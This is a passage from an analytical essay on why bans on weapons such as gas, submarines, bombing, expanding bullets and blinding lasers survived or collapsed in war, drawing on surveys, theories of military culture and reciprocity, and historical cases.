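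Allison and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Press and colleagues (2013) and Sagan and Valentino (2017) that found little evidence of a nuclear taboo among the public, since people's views depended on factors such as how effective a nuclear strike was compared with a conventional one. They also discuss an experiment in which people objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because they associated chemical weapons with "rogue" states. The survey by Allison and colleagues found the opposite order, which suggests that the public's ranking depends partly on the scenario.

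People may also hide what they think. Blair, Chu and Schwartz tested this with three list experiments in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022). In a list experiment, one group sees several ordinary statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and no respondent has to admit to agreeing. The researchers compared these results with answers to a direct question and found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misstated their views on using chemical weapons when asked openly.

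Direct surveys probably overstate how sincerely people reject gas, because some respondents hide their support for fear of what others will think. That fear is also evidence that a stigma exists. The stigma can restrain what people say in public without convincing everyone, though a leader who believed the public would secretly welcome a gas attack might be less afraid to order one.

Surveys of citizens are relevant to weapons prohibitions only if leaders pay attention to them. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which information about public opinion changed politicians' views on international issues, and in which public resistance made military officers more wary of recommending force. These findings make it plausible that stigma affects decision-makers, but they do not show how a government would act if it were losing a war. Respondents also have much less at stake in a hypothetical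 strike on behalf of Japan than in a war in which their own relatives are dying.

Public stigma also seems a poor explanation for some lasting bans, such as the one on using expanding bullets in war. Allison and colleagues suspect that Americans would not be very upset if soldiers fired these bullets, because shops sell them to civilians.

Opinion about newer weapons may be less settled. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which introduces a multi-country survey experiment, notes that ordinary surveys often find opposition to weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context, but many describe attacks on "terrorists", which may increase support.

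### Weapons that do not fit a service's way of fighting

By 1939, governments and the public had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and gas. The political scientist Legro noticed that all three were militarily significant and that governments entered the Second World War wanting to limit all of them. Governments broke the limits on submarine warfare soon after the fighting began and those on strategic bombing later, but the main European enemies did not use gas against each other. A general stigma or a general judgement that the weapons were useful cannot easily explain why the limits on gas held and the others did not.

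Legro argues that armed services prepare for the kind of war they believe in and neglect weapons that do not fit it. An air force that expects bombers to win wars will buy bombers, train their crews and look for reasons to send them. An army that values rapid movement may treat gas as an obstacle to its advance and never learn to use it well. When war comes, political leaders depend on these services for plans and advice, so they find the favoured weapon ready and the neglected one full of problems.

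In his 1994 article, Legro tests part of this idea by looking at accidents in the war between Britain and Germany. An accident can break a limit that both sides want to keep, for instance when a crew attacks the wrong target. Legro expected a service that favoured the forbidden kind of warfare to blame the enemy, publicise the incident and stress the advantages of escalating. A service that disliked it would play the incident down, accept that it was an accident and try to reassure the other side.

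Legro compared this account with three others. The military theorist Clausewitz treated accidents as part of the unpredictable "friction" of war, which gives no reason to expect escalation in one kind of warfare more than another. Theorists of the security dilemma expect escalation when each side fears that the other will gain by striking first. On a traditional view, all military organisations want freedom of action and prefer the offensive, so they should all resist restraint. Legro concluded that culture explained the British and German responses better than any of these.

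### Testing culture against advantage and norms

Legro tested the theory more broadly in his book *Cooperation Under Fire* and a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?* He examined eight cases from the Second World War, each covering one country's choices about submarines, bombing or gas. To identify a service's culture, he studied its planning documents, regulations, exercises and internal correspondence, and its members' memoirs. He used these to judge whether the service saw the restricted form of warfare as part of its proper job, and from that predicted whether the country would favour restraint or escalation.

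He compared these predictions with ones based on relative advantage, meaning whether a country would gain more than its enemy if both abandoned restraint. This is close to the low-value theory, but a weapon can be very useful to an army and still give it no relative advantage if it is at least as useful to the enemy.

Legro also measured the strength of the international norm against each kind of warfare. He looked at its specificity (how clearly it set out what was forbidden), its durability (how long it had existed and how well it had survived challenges) and its concordance (how widely governments accepted it). "Durability" here means the norm's record before the war, not whether countries obeyed it once the war began, which was what he wanted to explain.

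On these measures, the norm on submarines was the strongest of the three and the norm on bombing the weakest. Yet the limits on submarine warfare collapsed early, when they should have held best if strong norms were enough. Legro found that military culture explained the pattern better than either norm strength or relative advantage. For example, Germany's submariners had prepared for a war on shipping and British air force leaders believed in strategic bombing, while neither country's army had made gas central to its plans.

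The American submarine campaign contradicted his prediction. Before the war, the US Navy focused mainly on battles between fleets and trained its submariners to attack warships. A service with that culture should have favoured restraint towards merchant ships. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

Military value is an obvious explanation, since Japan was an island country that depended on imports. Anger at the attack and Germany's example may also have mattered. Whatever the reason, the navy quickly took up a kind of warfare its culture had not favoured. This suggests that culture is a weaker restraint when the weapon is already available. American submarines could sink freighters without much change, while an army that has neglected gas needs shells, protective equipment and trained troops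 before it can use gas on a large scale.

Another objection is that military culture may reflect what worked in the past. German naval officers had seen submarines sink many merchant ships in the First World War, so their enthusiasm for submarines could have come from experience as much as belief. Showing that culture has an independent effect would require services that had similar experience and needs but reached different views, or a service that kept its way of fighting after evidence showed that it no longer worked. Legro's theory allows for both, but clear examples are hard to find in a single war.

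Eight cases are also few for comparing three explanations, and they are not fully independent. Britain and Germany were responding to each other, so one country's escalation could cause the other's. A scholar who reads old plans knowing how the war turned out may also more easily notice the beliefs that fit the outcome. Legro reduced this risk by using several kinds of evidence from before the fighting, but he could not remove it.

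Most of the war against Japan also falls outside the eight cases, even though the later island battles could help to separate the effects of military culture from those of fear of retaliation. The American army had not built its way of fighting around gas, and the United States never used it there, as Legro's theory would predict. But Marshall, the head of that army, proposed using it.

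## The view that retaliation and workable rules decide

A government that wants to use a forbidden weapon, and feels no shame about it, may still hold back because it expects the enemy to answer in kind. On this view, a ban can keep even a useful weapon out of a war through reciprocity, provided the enemy would notice a breach, could respond to it, and would still be fighting when the response came.

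On this view, a treaty matters more as an offer than as a legal command. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 does not by itself explain why armies did not use gas in the Second World War. He thought it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce it.

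### A line that enemies can find without talking

Enemies can rarely negotiate limits during a war, so each has to guess which limits the other will recognise. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that they tend to settle on a limit that stands out. He compared them to two parachutists who land apart and have not agreed where to meet. If one once remarked that he would head for the highest hill, both will probably go there, even if the other hates climbing. A treaty can serve the same purpose as that remark, even if one side disliked it.

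"No gas" is a limit of this kind. A rule that allowed some gas would leave open how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies might have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and one of these rules might have been fairer to both sides, but neither side could count on the other to choose the same one.

Schelling saw the same pattern in the Korean War, where the armies could recognise a coastline, a river or a complete absence of atomic weapons as a limit. A limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to settle without talks. He also thought that a side might accept a limited defeat rather than break such a rule, because the two sides might not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening.

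Schelling said the analysis shows where to look for limits but not how likely enemies are to settle on them. Making a limit clear also does nothing to punish an army that crosses it.

### How quickly must the answer come?

An example with invented numbers shows when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Two enemies are observing a ban, and each scores zero while both comply. One then cheats and gains *g* in each of the *k* periods before the other retaliates. After that, both use the weapon and each loses *c* per period. The cheater values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, so a low *d* describes a government that is impatient or expects the war to end soon.

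The cheating state's total gain before retaliation is *g*(1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*k*−1)), which equals *g*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Its total loss afterwards is *c*·*d*^*k*/(1 − *d*). Restraint pays if the gain is no greater than the loss:

*g*(1 − *d*^*k*) ≤ *d*^*k*·*c*

With *g* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the result depends on how long the enemy takes to respond.

| Periods before retaliation (*k*) | Total gain from cheating | Total loss from retaliation | Does restraint pay? | Largest *g* at which restraint would pay |
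|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 9.00 | Yes | 9.00 |
| 2 | 7.60 | 8.10 | Yes, narrowly | 4.26 |
| 3 | 10.84 | 7.29 | No | 2.69 |

The weapon is equally useful in all three rows, but restraint fails in the last one because the enemy is slow to respond. A weapon with twice the value (*g* = 8) would stay unused if the enemy could retaliate after one period, while a less useful one (*g* = 3) would be used if retaliation took three periods.

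In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived a more general version of this condition, in which time runs continuously and the two states can benefit unequally from an agreement. He called the delay the "detection lag" and noted that if states could detect and answer cheating instantly, neither would gain from it. Unequal agreements are harder to enforce in his model because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating.

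Fearon also pointed out a selection effect. Governments that expect cheating to go unpunished have no reason to negotiate seriously, so most agreements that get signed will be ones that looked enforceable. A historian who studies only signed treaties will therefore see too few cases where detection was never feasible.

The threat of retaliation does not deter a state if *c* is negative, meaning that the state would rather both sides use the weapon than neither. A country with a large air force might feel this way about bombing an enemy that has few aircraft. *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner's short note on a book about the laws of war, describes this as one of two situations in which a state may break the law. In the other, the enemy would be better off without the rule, so the state cannot expect it to comply.

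### When the first breach wins the war

Retaliation also fails to deter if the first breach wins the war. The cheating state keeps its gain and never suffers the loss, so it does better by cheating than by showing restraint, however small *g* is and however quickly the enemy notices.

Using a weapon can be the better choice even when victory is uncertain. Suppose the enemy would normally retaliate after one period but might surrender first. The expected loss from retaliation is then 9 multiplied by the chance that the enemy fights on. Even if victory itself is worth nothing, restraint is the worse choice once the chance of surrender exceeds five in nine. If victory is worth 20, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

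Marginal military value, as defined earlier, leaves out the enemy's retaliation, so it corresponds roughly to *g*. If *g* alone decided whether an army used a weapon, the army would treat that weapon the same way against any enemy on whom it worked equally well. If the reciprocity view is right, the army would hold back against an enemy that can detect a breach and retaliate, and use the weapon against one that cannot. A ban on a very useful weapon could then survive a war, which the strong form of the utility view rules out.

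A defender of the utility view could reply that a war-winning weapon is just one with very high military value. That is partly right, and both views agree that such weapons are the hardest to restrain. But whether a weapon is decisive also depends on the state of the war, since an attack that would finish an exhausted enemy might achieve little against a fresh one. The speed of detection also does not depend on how well the weapon works.

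### Morrow's data on when states complied

The political scientist James Morrow studied a large number of wars in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and found that states enforce the laws of war on each other through reciprocity, which works better when both enemies have ratified the treaty. He described the data in more detail in draft chapters of a later book, included in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a set of papers for a New York University law seminar.

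Morrow and his assistants covered wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side treated the other on nine subjects. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. They sorted the cases into four levels of compliance by the severity and frequency of violations. Leaving out declarations of war, 41 per cent of the 947 cases showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent none.

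Enemies tended to behave alike. In a comparison of 1,066 cases, the two sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 and more than one level apart in only 76. This doesn't prove that they were responding to each other, since a bitter war could make both sides behave badly. Morrow therefore controlled for the intensity of the war, the balance of power, the type of government and the subject of the rule, and still found reciprocity. He also estimated that once one side had broken a rule, the other had an almost five in six chance of breaking it within five days. He acknowledged that this timing does not show that the second side meant to retaliate.

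Compliance varied greatly between types of rule. Each score below is the sum of the two enemies' compliance levels, so 2 means that both complied fully and 8 means that neither complied at all.

| Subject of the rule | Average combined score | Who can usually break it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.49 | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapons |
| Ceasefires and flags of truce | 3.29 | Local commanders |
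| Aerial bombing | 3.39 | Pilots and their commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 3.56 | Ship captains |
| Cultural property | 4.18 | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of the wounded | 4.24 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 4.64 | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of civilians | 5.09 | Any armed soldier |

Morrow attributes this order to noise, his term for the difficulty of telling what the other side is doing. If soldiers shoot prisoners, their enemies cannot easily tell whether the government ordered it or failed to control its men. A gas attack leaves less doubt, because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it. Reciprocity therefore works best for weapons that a government keeps under central control.

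The ranking places bombing and naval warfare above the treatment of prisoners, although the limits on bombing and submarines failed badly in the Second World War. One likely reason is that the average gives a small war in which nobody attacked merchant ships as much weight as a vast campaign against them. The score for chemical weapons is also too high. Morrow's team assumed that any state could have developed such weapons and counted an absence of reports as compliance, so some armies recorded as compliant had no gas to use.

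The data also cannot settle the argument between reciprocity and utility, because none of Morrow's variables measures how useful the forbidden act was. The best evidence comes from his list of 17 cases in which a state committed serious first violations much earlier than his statistics predicted. He judged that the state would have benefited on balance in 11 of them even if its victim had retaliated. Italy, for instance, bombed civilians in Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to respond in kind. This is what the reciprocity view predicts, though Morrow made these judgements knowing how the wars had gone.

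His prediction about victory was less accurate. He reasoned that a side close to winning has the strongest motive to break a rule, because one more success may end the war before the enemy can respond. But he found only nine serious first violations after a year or more of fighting, and a clearly winning side committed none of them. Nine cases are few, and most first violations came early, but these nine do not support the idea that approaching victory makes states break rules.

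Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratifying made no difference to how other governments behaved, except that reciprocity was stronger when the enemy had ratified too. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in them, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial ideology is at least as plausible an explanation for the difference in death rates.

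Chilton also doubts how far the findings apply to later wars. 196 countries had joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949 by the time he wrote, so membership is no longer a good sign of which ones intend to comply. Most armed conflicts are now civil wars, which the data do not cover.

### What makes a rule workable

A state must recognise cheating to retaliate against it, and the enemy can avoid retaliation only if its forces can obey the rule. Scharre and Lamberth list four conditions that make arms control feasible: the rule is clear, states can comply with it, they can verify that others comply, and the agreement needs few parties.

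Schelling's point also applies to treaties, where it favours clear rules. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a complete ban usually lasts better than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances, because armies allowed to use a weapon against some targets tend, in war, to use it against forbidden ones too. They recognise exceptions. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions look like complete bans but have complicated definitions in the fine print. American and Soviet leaders also kept to some very detailed nuclear agreements, perhaps because only two states had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

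Morrow's evidence is inconsistent on whether states responded more strongly to clear violations than to legally doubtful ones. In one part of the IILJ draft he reports that they did, and in another that the responses were about equally strong, at least when both states had ratified the treaty.

Governments may sincerely agree to a rule and then find that their forces cannot follow it without great danger, as happened with submarine crews in the Second World War. Retaliation then does little good, because the enemy cannot comply without giving up the weapon.

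Verification affects the delay before retaliation, *k* in the example. It does not always require inspectors. The 1993 convention provides for inspections because states can make chemical weapons in secret. The Washington Naval Treaty had no such provision, perhaps because governments could count one another's battleships themselves. The openness that verification requires can reassure a rival, but it may also reveal where a state's forces are weak.

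A ban's success depends on which states join as well as on whether enough do. A ban that most of the world accepts will achieve little if the states that make and use the weapon stay out.

These conditions are plausible, but they partly depend on military value. Governments can easily accept a simple, complete ban on a weapon they do not need. When they want to keep a weapon, they are more likely to insist on exceptions, which complicate the rule. The clearest bans may therefore have lasted partly because they covered the least useful weapons. Separating the two explanations would require a clear ban on a valuable weapon or a vague ban on a useless one.

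### When retaliation spreads the breach

Retaliation protects a ban only as a threat, because once a state carries it out, both sides are breaking the rule. Chilton reports that enemies that had both ratified a treaty were more likely to show restraint, but also more likely to retaliate for each other's violations.

Soldiers can start this process without any decision by their governments. The IILJ draft describes Japanese soldiers in the Second World War who pretended to surrender in order to draw Americans into the open. American soldiers and marines responded by ignoring white flags and no longer taking prisoners. They did this more to protect themselves than to punish anyone, but Japanese soldiers who really wanted to surrender lost their protection as a result.

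Mistakes make the problem worse. In the worked example, retaliation never ends once it has begun. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that one side mistakes an accident for a deliberate breach, mutual restraint lasts only 20 periods on average, even though neither government wants to end it.

A state could instead retaliate for a limited time and then return to the rule, but a response that is too mild will not deter cheating. With the same numbers and a delay of one period, retaliation must last at least six periods to outweigh the gain from one period of cheating. Morrow describes the same choice in practice, where a strong response may start a spiral that neither side wanted, but a weak one may give the enemy no reason to discipline its soldiers.

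Retaliation may stay within the type of rule that was first broken. Morrow looked for signs that states answered a violation of one rule by breaking another, such as by attacking civilians after the enemy mistreated prisoners, and found no regular pattern. He called this evidence weak, and it does not rule out individual cases.

Reciprocity also gives little protection to people who cannot hit back. Morrow thinks this is one reason the rules on civilians had the worst record in his data.

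## Expanding bullets and blinding lasers: did these bans last because they cost little?

Expanding bullets and blinding lasers should be the easiest cases for the utility view, since most armies have done without both and neither seems to offer much that lawful weapons do not. But the bans may also have lasted because the drafters wrote both rules narrowly, which left armies close substitutes, and because governments agreed on the laser ban before any army relied on the weapon.

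### Why Britain wanted a bullet that expands

An ordinary military rifle bullet has a lead core inside a hard metal jacket. The jacket keeps the bullet in shape, so it may travel some way through the body before turning sideways, or pass out the other side with much of its energy left. An expanding bullet has a tip that is hollow or not covered by the jacket. The tip flattens on impact, so the bullet slows sooner and tears a wider wound. In 1901 the surgeon Cuthbert Wallace described wounds with an unremarkable entry hole and, behind it, a large cavity and the ends of broken bone, which could be felt with a finger.

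Britain developed these bullets after replacing the .45-inch Martini-Henry rifle with the .303-inch Lee-Metford, which fired a smaller bullet. Veterans of an 1895 campaign in Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, complained that the smaller bullet did not stop determined men who charged at them. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet with an exposed tip, and factories in Britain made other expanding types. British forces used expanding bullets on the frontier and, in 1898, in Sudan. Two British writers, Hamilton and Barker, called them merciful because a bullet that stopped in one man would not hit the men behind him.

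### The argument at The Hague

Expanding bullets were not on Russia's programme for the 1899 peace conference. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised them after reports from Sudan had caused a public outcry. Supporters of a ban relied on experiments by Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, correctly objected that von Bruns had not used the Dum Dum bullet. He did not mention that other bullets in Britain's arsenals had much the same effect as the ones von Bruns had tested.

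Ardagh mainly argued that a "civilized" soldier would lie down when hit, while a "savage" would keep charging. A Russian delegate replied that this distinction went against the humanitarian spirit of the age. The Dutch also fought colonial wars, but one of their delegates said privately that their army was happy with fully jacketed bullets, which could reach enemies behind stockades and in jungle. So even in colonial warfare, the expanding bullet's value depended on whether the enemy charged or took cover.

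The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, said nobody had shown the Dum Dum bullet to be needlessly cruel. He thought a rule describing one kind of bullet would be easy to evade, and proposed banning any bullet that caused excessive injury. Other delegates answered that states would never agree on what was excessive, so a general rule would be easier to break and lead only to recriminations. The conference kept the specific wording, which gives as examples bullets whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core or has cuts in it. Only Britain and the United States voted against it.

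### Who gave up something useful?

Most of the states that voted to ban expanding bullets gave up almost nothing, because few armies other than Britain's used them in combat. These states also stood to deprive a rival of a weapon. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston complained that every modern rifle bullet caused terrible wounds, and that a bullet's speed and weight did more damage than its jacket design.

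Britain had more to lose from the ban, though perhaps not for the reason Ardagh gave. The declaration applied only to wars between its parties, so Britain could have signed it and still used Dum Dum bullets on the Indian frontier. Its refusal suggests it also wanted expanding bullets for a European war, possibly to break up cavalry or bayonet charges. Ardagh wrote that he would have accepted the restriction if he had been sure the English bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". British officials may also have worried that any general agreement would discredit the use of the bullets in the colonies.

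The vote therefore fits Royse's argument well, since states that did not need the weapon banned it and the state that valued it most stayed out. Britain's later behaviour fits less well. In the Boer War, which began a few months after the conference, it went back to the ordinary Lee-Metford bullet, although it had not accepted the declaration. It joined in 1907, when a new Liberal government wanted a reputation for supporting arms control. By then Britain had dropped its plans to use expanding bullets, but its military delegates still advised signing only if every state accepted the ban, because they feared meeting an enemy with bullets of "high stopping efficiency".

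British officers thus still saw some military value in the bullet when their government renounced it. Reputation and the expectation that others would comply seem to have outweighed that value, as the rival theories would predict. But Britain probably gave up little, since the declaration still let it use other bullets that caused severe wounds.

The ban on expanding bullets does not cover, for example, a fully jacketed bullet that turns over inside the body, so an army could issue such ammunition without breaking the rule. In 1914 the medical writer W. F. Stevenson noted that Germany's new pointed bullet tended to "tumble" when it met even slight resistance, with terrible effects.

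Narrow drafting is therefore partly compatible with the utility view, because drafters can reduce a weapon's marginal military value by choosing which substitutes to leave lawful. If the delegates had forbidden every rifle bullet that caused a severe wound, as Crozier's proposal might have done, armies would have lost far more military capability and had a stronger reason to break the ban.

### Police officers, pistols and the American position

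The ban has since become stronger in law. The ICRC regards it as customary law that binds all states, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made using expanding bullets a war crime in wars between states, and the court's member states extended the crime to civil wars in 2010. British, Canadian and Australian military manuals forbid the bullets.

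The United States has never joined the declaration and denies that it reflects customary law, a position the Defense Department reaffirmed after a review in 2013. Its law of war manual treats an expanding bullet as unlawful only if it is "calculated to cause superfluous injury", which is close to what Crozier wanted in 1899. The manual attributes the rarity of these bullets in war partly to practical problems, such as the risk of a weapon malfunctioning. If so, this supports the utility view, because armies have avoided the bullets for reasons unrelated to the ban. However, the explanation also helps the department's legal position, since restraint creates customary law only when states believe the law requires it.

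Police forces may lawfully use expanding bullets, and their reasons help explain why armies usually manage without them. A police officer often fires at close range with bystanders nearby, and wants a bullet that stops an attacker quickly without passing through him. A soldier more often needs to shoot through cover, equipment or body armour, and a bullet that flattens early penetrates these poorly.

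The difference is smaller when soldiers fight in cities or guard crowded places. Some American troops have complained that their standard rifle bullet, the M855, works poorly at the short ranges common in urban combat, much as British veterans complained about the Lee-Metford. When the US Army chose a new pistol in 2017, it also adopted a hollow-point cartridge, the M1153, for situations in which a bullet passing through its target might endanger others. This was a small purchase for a secondary weapon, but the weak form of the utility view predicts that the army of a country that had never accepted the ban would buy expanding bullets for the tasks in which they are most useful.

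### Laser weapons on the point of sale

Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances, and later to guide bombs and missiles. A beam too weak to damage a vehicle can still destroy part of a retina, because the eye focuses it on a tiny spot, making it about 100,000 times more intense. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by gathering more light.

*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) reports that at least five American laser weapons existed as prototypes by 1995. The most advanced portable one was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers fired from an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment but said it could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. The Chinese company Norinco was more open about its ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser on a tripod, which it advertised at an arms fair as able to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's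 eyes. Norinco said it could injure the naked eye at a range of two to three kilometres.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden tried again with Switzerland in 1986. She says the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. In 1994 it published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a picture of gassed soldiers on the cover. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign.

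The United States was the last country to openly oppose a ban on blinding lasers. Its army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was lawful, and in January 1995 its delegation was the only one to oppose any protocol. Human Rights Watch then published details of American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress called for a ban. On 1 September, the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and supported negotiations to ban their use. Three weeks later, governments met in Vienna to revise the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They failed to agree on landmines, the main subject, but adopted the laser protocol on 13 October.

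### What the protocol leaves lawful

Delegates in Vienna disagreed about what Perry's phrase "specifically designed" covered. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser that also had another purpose. The American delegation said the word covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The Red Cross pressed delegates to write that meaning into the text. The protocol therefore forbids lasers designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

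Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Delegates did agree to ban transfers as well as use, after Austria warned that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the treaty.

| Type or use of laser | Position under the 1995 protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Use and transfer forbidden; production and possession not forbidden |
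| Dazzler, which overwhelms a person's sight temporarily | Allowed, with feasible precautions against permanent blindness |
| Rangefinder or device for marking targets | Allowed, with the same precautions |
| Laser used against electronic sensors | Allowed, with the same precautions |
| Laser used against binoculars or a gunsight | Disputed |
| Laser designed to burn or kill | Not forbidden by this protocol |

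The dispute over binoculars arises because the protocol protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, and exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. But a low-energy laser can blind a person looking through binoculars without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental. In November 1995, a US Army legal memorandum gave a much looser reading, that governments had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers, not of individuals. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that Perry rejected this reading the following May.

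These gaps made the protocol easier to accept, because a ban on every laser that could blind would have covered equipment that modern armies needed every day. Doswald-Beck describes the article on blinding by lasers designed for other purposes as the most controversial. Britain and the United States feared that a strict text would expose soldiers to war crimes charges for accidents with rangefinders, and Britain said it would have had to restrict lasers that made other weapons more accurate. The final article instead requires governments to take "all feasible precautions", such as training their troops.

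But governments gave up more than the text required. Human Rights Watch thought Perry's announcement was worded to protect the LCMS. The day before the announcement, the Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the weapons and 25 training units, as part of a plan to buy about 2,500. On 5 October, while the Vienna talks were still under way, the Pentagon cancelled the programme, even though it could have defended the LCMS as a weapon against optics. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its laser from sale. If the United States and China had accepted the ban only because of its loopholes, they would have had good reason to use them.

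### The record since 1995

The protocol came into force in July 1998, and 109 states had joined by April 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Armies have kept using lasers that can damage eyes. Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* reports that American and British troops used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2009, accidents with American lasers in Iraq blinded one US soldier in one eye and led to the medical evacuation of three others. Drollette (2014) found that soldiers were clearly aiming lasers at people's eyes in combat, though the militaries involved denied any intention to blind.

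A dazzler can be hard to tell from a forbidden weapon because, as Doswald-Beck notes, a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The two differ mainly in what the designer intended, which is difficult for another state to verify.

Governments have also accused each other of pointing lasers at crews in peacetime. In 2018, the United States said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied this. In 2023, the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a "military-grade" laser. China said its crew had used hand-held devices to measure distance and speed. Neither incident shows that a state used a laser designed to blind permanently.

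### Was the blinding laser worth having?

There is good evidence that blinding lasers had little military value, although much of it comes from supporters of the ban. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and concluded that the lasers' military utility was "very limited". The gunner needs a clear line of sight and cannot easily tell whether he has hit anything, and smoke and dust weaken the beam. In tank warfare, long-range guided weapons already did most of what a laser could do. Against guerrillas or snipers, the lasers were heavy, expensive and unreliable.

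The Pentagon's conduct supports the same conclusion. By some estimates, it had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding one. It sent Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use it. As late as July 1995, the Army had no specific tactics for such weapons. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Lodal was defending the new policy at the time, but the spending and the lack of tactics predate the ban.

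Others thought the lasers more useful. American military studies in the early 1980s called them "highly effective force multipliers". Medical experts estimated in 1990 that a quarter to a half of soldiers without eye protection would lose some vision in a battle where the enemy used them. The US Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would make it dangerous to look towards the enemy through binoculars. Such fears may have encouraged the United States to accept a ban, since a cheap weapon that spread widely would threaten an army that depended on optics. The United States may have had more to lose than to gain from such lasers, like the large navies that were willing to ban submarines in 1899.

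An alleged use in war also casts doubt on the view that blinding lasers had little military value. A CIA document from June 1997 states that Iranian soldiers suffered more than 4,000 documented eye casualties from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980–88, enough to suggest that Iraq used some lasers specifically to injure people. If the figure is right, at least one army had found a use for them, which would contradict the Red Cross announcement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), that states had outlawed the weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield. It is safer to say that states banned it before any army had deployed it widely.

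### Is it better to kill than to blind?

The protocol forbids a laser that permanently blinds a soldier but not one that burns him to death. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, criticized this result in the Just Security article *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*. The Red Cross had argued that blindness leaves people "virtually unable to work or to function independently". Dunlap replied that many blind people live productive and happy lives, that medicine is making progress in restoring sight, and that the law may oblige armies to kill when a less lethal weapon would be enough.

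In a second article, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* (Just Security), he argued that a ban on a particular technology relies on a "snapshot in time" and cannot account for later improvements. He would rather regulate effects and allow any weapon that an army can use without causing unnecessary suffering or disproportionate harm to civilians.

Dunlap is right about the value of a blind person's life, and the case for the ban does not need the Red Cross's bleak description. The better reply is that most soldiers hit by conventional weapons survive. Peters, who worked as a consultant for Human Rights Watch, notes that weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Using blinding lasers instead would therefore save some lives but permanently disable many soldiers who would have recovered.

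Human Rights Watch argued that armies wanted blinding lasers in addition to rifles, to make an enemy easier to kill. A blinded soldier cannot take cover or return fire, so the laser might not save his life. If lasers replaced rifles instead, people could reasonably disagree about whether blinding or death is worse. The protocol still allows dazzlers for an army that wants to avoid killing, though these can cause permanent injury at short range.

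Dunlap's preference for general principles resembles Crozier's position in 1899 and has the same weakness, which is that governments can disagree about how a principle applies to a particular weapon. In 1988 the US Army applied the general rule against unnecessary suffering to blinding lasers and decided they were lawful, while many other governments concluded the opposite. A specific ban settles such disagreements in advance, though it may look arbitrary later.

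### Did it help to ban the laser early?

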